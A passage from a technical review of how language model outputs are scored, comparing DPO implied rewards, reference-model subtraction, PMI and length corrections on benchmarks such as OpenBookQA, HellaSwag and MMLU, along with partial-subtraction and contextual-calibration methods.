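On easy chat questions, three Qwen models gained 25 to 36 points when the reference was dropped. Qwen's developers say they used DPO but don't clearly document the reference model, so the benchmark may have used the wrong one. *RewardBench* also deliberately tried a similar but wrong reference, and accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. It gives no figures for that check, but a wrong reference looks worse than none, since all 14 models scored at least 59% without one.

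*RM-Bench* (2024) asks whether a score favours a correct reply over a subtly wrong one. It compared DPO models with ordinary reward models trained on the same data, using four sets of training data:

| Training data | DPO model alone | DPO model minus reference | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.4 | 62.1 | 60.1 |
| StackExchange | 53.6 | 59.9 | 56.9 |
| Nectar | 44.6 | 58.8 | 54.1 |
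| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 47.8 | 57.5 | 52.2 |

Subtracting the reference model's log-probability added 6 to 14 points and put the DPO model ahead of the reward model each time. *RM-Bench* presents correct and wrong replies in three styles, from concise to detailed with formatting, and pairs every correct version with every wrong one. A score that always favoured the shorter reply would get about half of the mixed-style pairs right, so part of the gain probably comes from removing length bias.

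These tests measure people's choices less than their names suggest. *RM-Bench* tests correctness, and *RewardBench* built most of its pairs semi-automatically and then checked them by hand. *RewardBench* also includes older test sets from research on human feedback, and DPO models do poorly on them even with the reference. The largest Tulu 2 model scored 97.5% on easy chat questions but 52.8% on the older sets, where several separate reward models exceeded 70%. Some, but not all, of those reward models had trained on data from the same sources.

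Raw scores also predict people's preferences poorly. Chen and colleagues found that most tuned models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm, one of these datasets, four models ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly with raw scores and 53% to 54% after length normalisation. Preferred replies tend to be longer, which would explain the below-chance accuracy. Chen and colleagues still consider the raw ranking more important in practice than the log-ratio, because a chatbot's replies are samples from its own probabilities. That is a good argument for using raw scores to predict how the chatbot will behave, but it doesn't make them better at predicting what people like.

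Newer results suggest that the implied reward is a weak predictor of preference even with the right reference. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, the log-ratio for Tulu-3-8B-DPO picked the preferred reply 55.4% of the time, against 70.0% for a separately trained reward model of the same size. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) argues that the implied reward is weak because it depends more on particular tokens, while a separate reward model depends more on the model's internal representation of the whole reply. The direct evidence that the reference term helps dates from 2024 and comes mainly from pairs in which one reply is known to be better. It is still unknown whether the term helps predict human votes on current models.

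A published "implied reward" may also contain no reference. When the reference model is unavailable, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets its probability to 1, whose log is zero, which leaves the raw score. Some training methods omit the reference by design. SimPO, as described in *ξ-DPO* (2026), trains on the average log-probability per token and avoids keeping a second model in memory. For a model trained this way, that average is the implied reward, and subtracting a reference would measure something else.

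### How training changed the effect of context

The training effect can't show whether training taught a model to give a reply to this question or to give it everywhere. The *double difference* can. It subtracts the starting model's context effect from the tuned model's:

$$D(x,y) = \big[s_T(y \mid x) - b_T(y)\big] - \big[s_R(y \mid x) - b_R(y)\big]$$

Rearranging the four terms gives the training effect with the question minus the training effect without it. In the example, training raised the remark about boundaries by 5 points after both the question and the neutral prompt. Its double difference is therefore zero, as expected for a stock phrase that the chatbot has learned to use regardless of the topic. "It depends." has a double difference of 2, because training lowered it by 2 points after the neutral prompt and did not change it after the question. So "It depends." has the higher double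 difference, although the training effect after the question was 5 points higher for the other reply.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured the context effects that go into such a comparison, in base and instruction-tuned versions of three model families. They scored a sentence such as "Paris is part of France." as a reply to the question "Which country is Tokyo in?", with and without the same sentence before the question, and divided the difference by the number of tokens. Sentences became more probable after appearing in the prompt, even when they were false. The effect was smaller in larger models, so the two models in a double difference should be the same size. Otherwise a difference in size can look like an effect of training.

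*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) made a similar comparison using behaviour instead of log-probabilities. It measured how often models agree with a belief stated in the prompt, then subtracted the tuned model's rate from the base model's. Most base models agreed at least as often as their tuned versions. Qwen3-8B was an exception, since its tuned version agreed 18.1% more than the base model did. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't change the response to context in the same direction in every model family.

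Tuning may also change some context effects very little. *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) finds that the PMI between a question and the documents supplied with it helps predict accuracy in both base and tuned models, and infers that tuning barely affects this PMI. The inference is weak, because a score can predict accuracy in both models even if its values are quite different in each.

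The double difference combines four scores, so if the scores' errors are independent and equally large, its standard error is twice that of a single score. The starting model also has to handle the same prompt. If a base model responds weakly to a question because of the chat template, the double difference includes that formatting problem in the measured effect of training.

### When the two models don't match

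Unrelated models may differ in tokenizer and size, which a model and its own starting point usually share. If the tokenizers differ, the summed scores of a whole reply can still be compared, because both estimate the log-probability of the same string, but per-token averages and token-by-token differences can't. Suppose two models both give "Wisdom" a probability of 0.1, one as a single token and the other as "Wis" followed by "dom". The token "Wis" then has a probability of at least 0.1 in the second model and perhaps 0.0001 in the first, a gap of at least 6.9 in natural log-probability, even though both models give the whole word the same probability. When Christian and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of Gemma and Llama directly, they used only the 82 nouns on their list that are in both vocabularies.

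Differences in quality between the two models are harder to remove. A better language model gives most well-written text a higher probability, and the gain grows with length. If the tested model is better by 0.2 points per token, a 40-token reply gains 8 points over the reference and a 10-token reply gains 2. This puts the long reply 6 points ahead, although neither model has learned to favour it. Subtracting a weaker model's scores can therefore reverse the usual bias towards short replies.

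*Dr. SoW* (2024) uses this gap to label replies as preferred when a stronger model gives them a higher probability relative to a weaker one. It treats DPO's implied reward as the special case where the two models are the same model before and after DPO. This method can save human labelling if stronger models tend to favour text that people like. It also shows why a high log-ratio between models of unequal quality needn't reflect preference training.

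The difference between the two models' scores rewards fluency more when the reference model is weaker. Suppose a strong model gives fluent text −1 point per token and clumsy text −5.5, while a very small one gives them −4 and −6. After subtraction, fluent text scores 3 points per token and clumsy text scores 0.5, a difference of 25 points over ten tokens. The weakest reference assigns all tokens equal probability, so subtracting its score adds the same amount for every token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this adds 11.5 points per token, which almost always ranks the longer of two ordinary replies first.

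The log-ratio can also be large for tokens that are very improbable under both models. If one model gives a meaningless token a probability of 10⁻¹² and the other gives it 10⁻⁸, the log-ratio is 9.2, while a sensible word whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 gets only 1.1. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the sensible word 0.44 and the meaningless token almost nothing. To test this, they fine-tuned Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and the weighted score recovered those words better than the other measures they tried.

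They then asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and compared Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B. "Freedom" had the highest weighted score in Llama's favour. The token most in Gemma's favour was a formatting mark for bold text, which reflects a layout habit, followed closely by "Love". More than one log-ratio supports the contrast between the two words. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and reward models built on the two families differ in the same way.

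## Effects on benchmark accuracy

In 2021, Holtzman and colleagues compared PMI with other scoring rules on four GPT-2 and four GPT-3 models. They used 13 datasets, some with two parts, for a total of 16 tests, and gave the models no solved examples. PMI had the highest accuracy, or tied for it, on 62.5% to 86.7% of the tests, depending on the model. The 86.7% figure, for the GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters, looks too high, because the paper's full results show PMI ahead on 12 of 16 tests for that model, or 75%. PMI still had the highest accuracy on far more tests than any other rule for every model.

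The table gives eight kinds of result for the largest GPT-3 model. The "Baseline alone" column gives the accuracy from ranking the options by baseline score, without the question.

| Test | Chance | Baseline alone | Raw score | Per-token score | PMI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC, harder part | about 25 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
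| COPA | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| StoryCloze | 50 | 51.9 | 79.3 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| BoolQ | 50 | 37.8 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| ARC, easier part | about 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The baseline column helps explain the others. On OpenBookQA, the option that is most probable without the question is correct only 10.6% of the time, far less often than a random pick. The wrong options tend to be more common phrases, so raw scoring is biased towards them. Subtracting the baseline removes that bias and raises accuracy by 24.8 points. On HellaSwag and the easier part of ARC, the most probable option is correct more often than chance, and the subtraction lowers accuracy. The column shows only which option has the highest baseline score, not by how much, so it doesn't fully predict the effect of the subtraction. On COPA, the baseline is above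 chance, yet PMI still gains 4 points over raw scoring.

Solved examples in the prompt reduce the gain. Without them, PMI scoring beat raw scoring on CommonsenseQA by 10.3 points for the model with 6.7 billion parameters and by 5.7 points for the largest model. With four examples, the gains were 4.2 and 2.9 points. The examples probably make the right kind of phrase more likely, which leaves less for the subtraction to correct.

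### Where the subtraction lowered accuracy

Holtzman and colleagues name three datasets on which PMI didn't consistently do best, and a different rule did best on each.

On HellaSwag, the most accurate method was scoring each ending by its average log-probability per token. GPT-2 wrote the wrong endings for this dataset, a second language model filtered them, and people checked the result. Many wrong endings are therefore on topic but odd even when read alone. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that the test depends more on whether an ending makes sense by itself than on how well it follows from the passage.

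Two invented endings to a passage about baking show why this hurts PMI. "She puts the pan in the oven" has a conditional score of −14 and a baseline score of −18. "She puts the oven in the pan" has a conditional score of −20 and a baseline score of −25. Raw scoring picks the sensible ending by 6 points. PMI picks the absurd one, 5 to 4, because the passage raised its score slightly more. The sensible ending's baseline score was already 7 points higher, and PMI subtracts that advantage.

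This problem was worse with larger models. On HellaSwag, per-token scores beat PMI by 7.2 points with the smallest GPT-3 model and by 23.7 points with the largest. Accuracy from the baseline score alone rose from 31.1% to 43.5% over the same range. The larger models were evidently better at recognising odd sentences without the passage, so the subtraction discarded more useful information.

Raw scoring did best on the easier part of ARC. ARC's creators put a question in the harder part only if two simple programs both failed on it, one that searched a collection of texts and one that counted which words occur together. The easier questions therefore have answers that resemble common text. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among the correct answers, such as "ocean water evaporates and then condenses in the air" for how clouds form. The prior is therefore informative here, as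 in the case described earlier. Corrected scoring again lost more accuracy as model size grew, going from 5.7 points below raw scoring to 10.2.

On BoolQ, the best strategy was usually to give the more common of the two answers every time, which scores 62.2%. PMI beat that only with the largest model, which reached 64.0%. The smallest GPT-3 model scored 53.5% with PMI. Holtzman and colleagues think the questions required more reasoning than these models could do. If a question hardly changes the model's answer scores, subtracting the unconditional log-probabilities leaves little except noise.

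The authors based these explanations on examples they read after seeing the results, which is weak evidence on its own. Baseline-only accuracy is well above chance on both HellaSwag and the easier part of ARC, which independently supports two of the explanations.

### A limit on surface form competition

Higher accuracy doesn't show that PMI works for the reason its proposers gave, which is that it corrects for competition between different strings that express the same answer. In 2023, Wiegreffe and colleagues found a way to check when such competition could have changed a model's choice.

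Measuring directly how much probability each option loses to its synonyms would require a list of every string that means the same thing. Researchers instead add up the probabilities of the listed options, because the remainder is the most that synonyms could have taken. Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "Puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other strings. Even if all of those strings meant "Puddle", its total would be only 0.45, and "Whirlpool bath" would still rank first.

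For options *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, in order of probability, competition cannot have changed the choice if

$$1 - \sum_k P(y_k \mid x) < P(y_1 \mid x) - P(y_2 \mid x)$$

The left side is the probability outside the list, and the right side is the top answer's lead over the second. If the two probabilities had been 0.45 and 0.35, the remaining 0.20 would have exceeded the lead of 0.10, and competition could have determined which answer ranked first.

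The calculation assumes that no option is the beginning of another, as "Cup" is of "Cup holder". Wiegreffe and colleagues found at most 24 such pairs among 1,140 MMLU questions and none among 500 OpenBookQA questions.

The condition can rule out competition but can't show that it occurred, because the probability outside the list might belong to synonyms or to text unrelated to any option, such as "I don't know".

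### Listing the options in the prompt

Wiegreffe and colleagues applied the condition to three base models and three instruction-tuned ones on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. They compared the cloze format with two formats that list the options, one scoring each option's full text and the other scoring its letter. The table shows their MMLU results with one solved example, listing the base models first. "Ruled out" is the percentage of questions for which competition cannot have changed the raw choice.

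| Model | Cloze: ruled out | Cloze: raw | Cloze: PMI | Listed text: ruled out | Listed text: raw | Listed text: PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 0.9 | 33.9 | 34.7 | 37.5 | 30.8 | 28.5 |
| GPT-3 curie | 1.4 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 25.1 | 31.2 | 31.0 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 2.8 | 38.5 | 41.8 | 51.9 | 38.1 | 31.6 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 1.3 | 38.1 | 42.1 | 65.6 | 38.6 | 32.0 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 1.1 | 34.2 | 39.9 | 88.9 | 52.9 | 39.8 |
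| text-davinci-003 | 3.8 | 47.5 | 51.9 | 94.6 | 64.4 | 55.2 |

In the cloze format, the four options together had less than 5% of the probability on average, so the condition almost never held. Listing the options in the prompt showed the model which strings to use, and the condition then held much more often. With the list but no solved example, it held for 86% of the questions for FLAN-T5 and 92% for text-davinci-003, but for only 3% to 6% for the three base models, which needed an example as well.

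When the models answered with letters, one example raised the share to between 78% and 100%. Scoring the full text is a better test of whether a list removes competition between wordings, because a letter has hardly any synonyms to compete with.

Putting the answer options in the prompt, to remove competition from other strings, didn't reliably raise accuracy. The two weakest base models lost about 3 points, davinci barely changed, and the two strongest tuned models gained 17 to 19 points. Across prompt formats and numbers of examples on MMLU, the rank correlation between accuracy and the options' total probability was −0.84 for both OPT-30B and curie, but 1.00 for FLAN-T5.

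These results are less surprising because accuracy depends only on how the options rank. Listing the answer options in the prompt can raise every option's probability from 0.1% to 20% without changing their order. In a test without solved examples, Wiegreffe and colleagues added the list and the question to the prompt separately. The list alone raised the options' total probability on MMLU from about 0% to 67%, and accuracy from 24% to 30%. Adding the question raised the total by another 3 points on average and accuracy by about 12 points. The list mainly showed the models which strings to produce, and the question helped them choose the right one.

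Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the base models may have lost accuracy because a list of options looks less like the ordinary text they were trained to continue. Instruction tuning, by contrast, often includes prompts with listed options. FLAN-T5's training data also included CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, so MMLU is the fairer test for that model.

When the prompt listed the answer options, subtracting the baseline usually lowered accuracy. On MMLU, accuracy fell by 13.1 points for FLAN-T5 and 9.2 points for text-davinci-003. The baseline prompt was only "The correct answer is:", without the list, so the corrected scores favoured rare phrases, as described earlier. Wiegreffe and colleagues also tried a baseline prompt that included the list, which they report, without figures, did even worse. A baseline that isolates the question's effect more cleanly therefore isn't necessarily better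 for accuracy.

OpenBookQA was again an exception. With one example and the options listed as text, PMI raised davinci's accuracy from 41.7% to 49.6% and text-davinci-003's from 77.0% to 80.2%. PMI favors rarer phrases, which helps on a test whose wrong options are common phrases, even if that preference comes from a poorly matched baseline.

### What remains of the original explanation

In the cloze format, PMI raised accuracy in 88 of the 90 combinations of model, dataset and number of examples that Wiegreffe and colleagues tried. On OpenBookQA without examples, the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 base model they tested rose from 33.6% to 57.8%, almost the same result as in the earlier study. The claim that the gain comes from resolving surface form competition is doubtful.

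With the options listed as text, competition could have affected at most 11.1% of FLAN-T5's answers on MMLU. Changing only those answers could have lowered accuracy by at most 11.1 points, but PMI lowered it by 13.1, so it must also have changed answers that competition could not have affected.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that there is no general reason for PMI to choose the answer that would win without competition, which is the one whose names have the largest total probability. Suppose that "Canada" has a probability of 60% after a question and 50% after the neutral prompt, while "Belize" has 10% and 0.01%. If neither answer has another name, there is no competition to correct, and "Canada" has the larger total. PMI picks "Belize", because its probability rose by a factor of 1,000 and that of "Canada" by a factor of only 1.2.

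An answer that suits many questions has a high baseline score, so PMI penalises it on every one of them. This has been described as a new kind of competition, between questions.

The COPA Flipped results discussed earlier also failed to show that removing competition produces the gain. Together, the evidence fits a simpler account in which PMI mainly corrects for how common each phrase is, and helps where common phrases are often wrong. Competition may still lower the score of a rare synonym such as "U.S. of A.", but the condition holds so rarely in the cloze format that these experiments can't show how much of the gain comes from removing competition.

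For base models, Wiegreffe and colleagues still recommend the cloze format with a correction such as PMI. They tested models from 2023 or earlier, so the accuracies may not apply to newer models, but the arithmetic of the condition holds for any model.

### A separate rule for each test

No single correction worked best in every case, so evaluators could choose among them, and this had made published scores hard to compare. Gu and colleagues list four published scores for Falcon-7B on the harder part of ARC, ranging from 42.4% to 47.9%. One setup used 25 solved examples and the others used none. The corrections also differed, and it isn't clear which one was used for one of the four scores.

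The OLMES standard fixes one correction per test for the cloze format. It bases each choice on a comparison of raw, per-token, per-character and PMI scores for 15 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, run on ten tests with five solved examples in the prompt. For seven of the tests, the table shows how many models did best with each of two corrections.

| Test | Models best with PMI | Models best per character | Correction in OLMES |
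|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 15 | 0 | PMI |
| ARC, harder part | 10 | 5 | PMI |
| CommonsenseQA | 8 | 5 | PMI |
| MMLU | 8 | 7 | Per character |
| BoolQ | 1 | 7 | None |
| ARC, easier part | 0 | 13 | Per character |
| HellaSwag | 0 | 15 | Per character |

The pattern matches the 2021 results, even though the models are different and were given solved examples. PMI came out ahead in every comparison on OpenBookQA and in none on HellaSwag or ARC-Easy. This suggests that whether PMI helps depends more on how a test's answer options were written than on the model.

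Gu and colleagues considered more than accuracy when choosing a correction for each test. For the three tests that use PMI, they argue that the answers tend to contain unexpected words, such as "Whirlpool bath". Because PMI requires extra computation, they use it only where they see a strong reason to. That explains why MMLU and CommonsenseQA have different corrections, although PMI gave the highest accuracy for eight models on each. MMLU has 14,042 questions with four options, so PMI could require up to 56,168 extra runs, and the per-character score was on average within 0.4 points of the best choice.

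For BoolQ, Gu and colleagues accept that PMI could remove a model's bias towards "yes" or "no", but they argue that a model ought to be able to produce such common words without this correction, especially after seeing both in the examples. Per-character scores were slightly better for some models, which they call an accident because "yes" has one more letter than "no", so dividing by length favours it. The choice of scoring method makes no difference for WinoGrande, in which the model picks the word that fits a sentence, because the completion is the same for both options and only the context changes, as in COPA Flipped.

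OLMES reports the better of a model's cloze score and its score when answering with letters, so the PMI correction affects the published score only if the cloze score is higher. On the harder part of ARC, this was true for nine of the 15 models. The strongest model, Llama3-70B, scored 69.0% in the cloze format with PMI and 93.7% with letters, a far larger difference than any correction could make. PMI is therefore mainly useful for measuring small models and models early in training.

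*Dual-objective Language Models* used the OLMES corrections to evaluate 50 models with 470 million parameters each, all in the cloze format. It applied PMI to the same three tests as OLMES and per-character scores to five others. For BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, it used the raw score of the whole sentence. Each model's final result was an average over the nine tests, so the three tests scored with PMI made up a third of it.

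### Judging a correction by its signal during training

A developer comparing partly trained models needs a score that reliably shows which is better, and the correction with the highest accuracy may not provide it. In October 2026, Qian and colleagues objected that OLMES's settings are based on convention and accuracy. They judged corrections, along with seven other choices such as prompts and formats, by three properties of the scores a setup produces during training.

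They define these properties as follows:

- *Monotonicity* is how steadily scores rise with training. For each model, it is the rank correlation between the number of training tokens and the score, averaged over models. A value of 1 means that every later checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) scores higher.
- *Non-randomness* is how clearly scores exceed chance. It is the best model's final score minus the chance level, divided by the noise. The noise is the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last five checkpoints, averaged over models.
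- *Ranking consistency* is how well the order of the models holds from one checkpoint to the next. It is the average Kendall's tau between neighbouring checkpoints, leaving out the earliest part of training, when the order is very unstable.

For example, if the best model ends at 40% on a test with a chance level of 25%, and scores vary by 1.5 points between late checkpoints, non-randomness is (40 − 25)/1.5 = 10.

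The main experiment used 26 models with 2 billion parameters. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish text, and models for the same language differed only in their training data. Qian and colleagues scored 11 checkpoints of each. They also scored checkpoints of three larger multilingual models, OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B. To compare corrections, they took pairs of setups that differed only in the correction and counted how often each correction did better, with a tie counting as half a win.

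For the 2-billion-parameter models, PMI won 66% of its comparisons on non-randomness (how far scores are above chance relative to their noise), more than raw or per-character scores did. It won 18% on monotonicity (how steadily scores rise as the models learn), the lowest share of the three.

These two findings are compatible. On a benchmark where rare options are usually correct, PMI might score 45% at both the first and last checkpoints, because it leans towards rare options from the start, while raw scoring might climb from 20% to 35% as the model learns. With equal noise, PMI would have the higher non-randomness, but only the raw score would show that the model had improved. Qian and colleagues don't test this explanation, but the OpenBookQA results above show that benchmarks where rare options are usually correct do exist.

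The way they turned scores into results may also have contributed. Besides accuracy, they used the *answer probability*, which is the exponential of the correct option's score. This is an ordinary probability for raw scores, but for PMI scores it is a ratio that can exceed 1, as they note. For "Whirlpool bath" in the running example, it would be about 1,100, so a few rare answers can dominate an average. They give the chance level of answer probability as 0, but a model that ignored its context would have a ratio of 1. If they also used 0 for the PMI version, they overstated its distance from chance.

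For the three larger models, PMI's win rate on non-randomness fell from 66% to 17%. This is a share of comparisons and not an accuracy, so it doesn't mean that the models scored near chance. It means that the other corrections usually separated the models from chance more clearly. Qian and colleagues also combined the three properties into an overall score between 0 and 1, based on how each setup ranked among all the others:

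| Correction | 2-billion-parameter models | Three larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Per character | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| None | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| PMI | 0.41 | 0.32 |

PMI correction did not improve overall accuracy for the small models and clearly reduced it for the larger ones. This decline with scale fits Wiegreffe and colleagues' finding that weaker models gain most from the subtraction, but the evidence comes from only three larger models, which were trained in different ways.

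The evidence on PMI is limited, despite the number of models. French had no PMI accuracies, and Spanish had them for only five of 11 tests. Finnish contributed ten tests and Norwegian 14. Only Norwegian had PMI versions of the probability-based measures. Results also varied by language. PMI had the highest win rate in Spanish for the small models, based on those five tests. None of the models was trained on English alone or tested in English, the language of the OLMES comparison.

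The study also computed the baseline score from an empty context, which Holtzman and colleagues had abandoned as too erratic. A noisy baseline, rather than the subtraction itself, could have weakened the signal. The study is therefore good evidence against using PMI with an empty baseline to track training on these tests, but weaker evidence against the OLMES version, which uses "Answer:" as the baseline context and applies PMI only to selected tests.

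### Choosing the correction by its results

An evaluator who tries several corrections and reports the best accuracy will overstate what the model can do, partly because of chance, even if every correction is reasonable. On a test with 500 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points. If four corrections all had this true accuracy and their errors were independent, the best of the four would average about 52.3%. The real excess is smaller because the corrections use the same questions and conditional scores, so they often agree. The excess grows if the evaluator also picks the best prompt and format.

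Qian and colleagues measured a similar effect for prompts. They compared the average accuracy over several prompts with the accuracy of the best prompt for each test. The best-prompt accuracy was 3.0 points higher at the first checkpoint, after only 2 billion tokens of training, and 5.3 points higher by the end of training. Using the best prompt also raised non-randomness in 80% of the comparisons, partly because the researchers compared the best of several prompts with the chance level for a single prompt.

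The second part of the problem doesn't shrink as the test gets longer. Whether common answers should keep their advantage depends on how often they are correct, and an evaluator who uses the answer key to decide is giving the model that information. In an extreme case on BoolQ, a model that ignores the question and always gives the answer that is less often correct scores 37.8%. If a correction makes it always give the other answer, its reported score rises by 24.4 points to 62.2%, even though it still ignores the question.

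Using a fixed correction for each test, as OLMES does, limits both effects. Gu and colleagues found that choosing the best correction for each model separately would raise accuracy by an average of 1.1 points on BoolQ and at most 0.6 on the other tests. But they chose the fixed corrections partly by accuracy on the same benchmarks, so the absolute scores may still be slightly too high. Comparisons between models should be less affected, because every model gets the same correction.

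Choosing the correction on a development set, as GPT-3's developers did, removes most of the inflation from chance, because the test questions are new. The choice can still use information about whether common answers tend to be correct, since development and test questions usually come from the same source. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, dividing by the unconditional probability improved GPT-3's development-set results on only five of the 17 datasets they examined, a much lower share than the 2021 comparison suggests, so a reader who saw only the tests for which the developers adopted the correction would think that it nearly always helps.

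Choosing the correction before running any model, as Huynh did for the clue-giving task, avoids both problems, as long as the choice isn't based on earlier results from the same test. Reporting accuracy under every correction also helps, because it shows readers whether a difference between two models depends on which correction is used.

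## Over-correction towards rare answers, and milder corrections

Subtracting the full baseline score helps on some tests and hurts on others, partly because it can rank rare answers too high. Several milder corrections subtract only part of the baseline score, or subtract less when the question has a strong effect.

### The ceiling on common answers

An answer's PMI score has a maximum, which is 8 for "Cup" and 19 for "Whirlpool bath", so a common answer can be almost certain and still rank below a rare one. If a question raised the probability of "Cup" to nearly 1, its PMI score would be just under 8. "Whirlpool bath" would rank higher if its conditional log-probability were above −11, which is a probability of about 1 in 60,000.

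That ranking would be right if both answers were equally likely to be correct beforehand and both baseline scores were accurate. But a model has little data for estimating the baseline score of a rare phrase. A score of −19 is a probability of about 1 in 180 million. If the true figure were 1 in 9 million, the model's estimate would be too low by a factor of 20, and the PMI score would be 3 points too high.

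An error in the baseline alone carries over in full to the PMI score, because the subtraction cancels only errors that both runs share. Picking the highest score makes this worse, because it favours answers whose errors happen to raise their scores. If four options are equally good and their baseline scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winning PMI score is about 2 points too high on average. Rare options are likely to have the largest errors, so they win more often than they should.

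In *ANPMI*, Cho, So and Lee (2025) show how a baseline can bias the choice even among single letters. They tested the instruction-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B on MMLU with the options listed, scored the four letters, and computed the baseline scores without any prompt.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 23.0% | 24.7% | 25.5% | 26.9% |
| Baseline score | −9.14 | −10.08 | −10.27 | −9.95 |
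| Share chosen by PMI score | 12.4% | 31.7% | 33.3% | 22.7% |

PMI scoring chose letters with higher baseline scores less often. "A" has to be about three times as probable as "C" after the question to outrank it. Cho and colleagues attribute the pattern to the lower ceiling for "A", but the empty baseline prompt is at least as likely a cause. Many documents begin with the word "A", so the letter has a high probability at the start of a text. It may not have the same advantage over the other letters after a list of four options, and in that case the subtraction creates a bias against "A" instead of removing one in its favour.

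### Subtracting part of the baseline

The simplest remedy is to multiply the baseline score by a weight *w* between 0 and 1 before subtracting it:

$$s_w(x, y) = s(y \mid x) - w\,b(y)$$

A weight of 0 gives the raw score and a weight of 1 gives the PMI score. In the running example, "Cup" scores −7 + 8*w* and "Whirlpool bath" scores −12 + 19*w*, so "Whirlpool bath" ranks higher when *w* is above 5/11, or about 0.45. More generally, a rarer answer overtakes a common one when *w* is larger than the gap between their conditional log-probabilities divided by the gap between their unconditional log-probabilities.

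One reason to use a weight below 1 is that common answers may be correct more often. With *w* = 0.5, "Cup" keeps an advantage of 5.5 points, which would be right if it had been about 245 times as likely to be correct beforehand, but few tests favor one answer that strongly. Errors in the baseline are a better reason, because the less reliable an estimate is, the less of it an evaluator should subtract.

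No fixed weight suits every question, though. In the version of the tea question where PMI wrongly chose "Cup holder", that answer had a conditional deficit of 1 and a baseline deficit of 3, so any weight above 1/3 gives the wrong answer. But the bath question needs a weight above 5/11.

### Tuning the weight on validation data

Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026), in *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, tuned such weights for small English models that they had adapted to four other languages. Their score mixes the PMI score and the conditional score, with weights of 1 − λ and λ, and adds a separately weighted bonus for length. Leaving out the bonus, the mixture is partial subtraction with *w* = 1 − λ:

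$$(1-\lambda)\big[s(y \mid x) - b(y)\big] + \lambda\,s(y \mid x) = s(y \mid x) - (1-\lambda)\,b(y)$$

They tried 11 values for each of the two settings and kept whichever of the 121 combinations was most accurate on validation data. The table gives their choices of λ converted to weights on the baseline. XCOPA and XStoryCloze are multilingual versions of COPA and StoryCloze, and Belebele tests reading comprehension.

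| Language | XCOPA | XStoryCloze | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 0 | Not tested | 0 |
| Indonesian | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Swahili | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | Not tested | 0.6 |

Half of the ten weights are zero, and none is above 0.6, so full subtraction was never the best choice. The weights also differ between languages on the same test, but some of that variation is probably noise. XCOPA has only 100 validation questions per language, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and a search over 121 combinations can easily pick one that scored well by chance.

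Tuning also requires questions with known answers, and it can make comparisons between models unfair. For comparability, Cruz and colleagues applied the weights tuned for their own models to the two competing methods they trained themselves. But weights that suit one model's baseline scores may not suit another's. Their method beat the closer competitor by only about 2.3 points on average, and the tuning may account for part of that lead.

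### Contextual calibration

Another approach keeps the full subtraction and improves the baseline. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied prompts that contain a few solved examples, mainly for classifying text. They found that reordering four example film reviews could change a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model was biased towards labels that were frequent among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt and words that are common in general. In a test with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

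Their method, *contextual calibration*, estimates all these biases together:

1. Keep the instructions and solved examples, but replace the text to be classified with a content-free string such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability of each label and rescale the probabilities to add up to one. For one prompt with two example reviews, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%, which leaves 38.2% for "Negative".
3. Restore the real text and divide each label's new probability by the one from step 2.
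4. Choose the label with the highest result.

If a real review gets 60% for "Positive", the results are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the method labels the review negative. It chooses "Positive" only if that answer's original probability is above 61.8%. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three content-free inputs, "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string. They report gains of up to 30 points in average accuracy and less variation between prompts.

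For one-token labels, this is the PMI score with a carefully matched baseline prompt, so its ratio has the same upper limit, 1 divided by the label's baseline probability. "Positive", with a baseline of 61.8%, can't get a ratio above about 1.6, while a label with a baseline of 1% could reach 100.

Zhao and colleagues also tried subtracting the content-free probability itself, without taking logarithms. This boosts rare answers much less than division does. Suppose one answer rises from 50% to 60% and another from 1% to 3%. Division ranks the second answer higher, because its probability tripled while the first's grew by a factor of only 1.2. Subtraction ranks the first answer higher, because it gained 10 percentage points and the second gained 2. Division was more accurate for classification, but subtraction was more accurate when the model had to generate an answer from a vocabulary of about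 50,000 tokens. This fits the argument about rare answers, because a large vocabulary contains many rare tokens that division could inflate.

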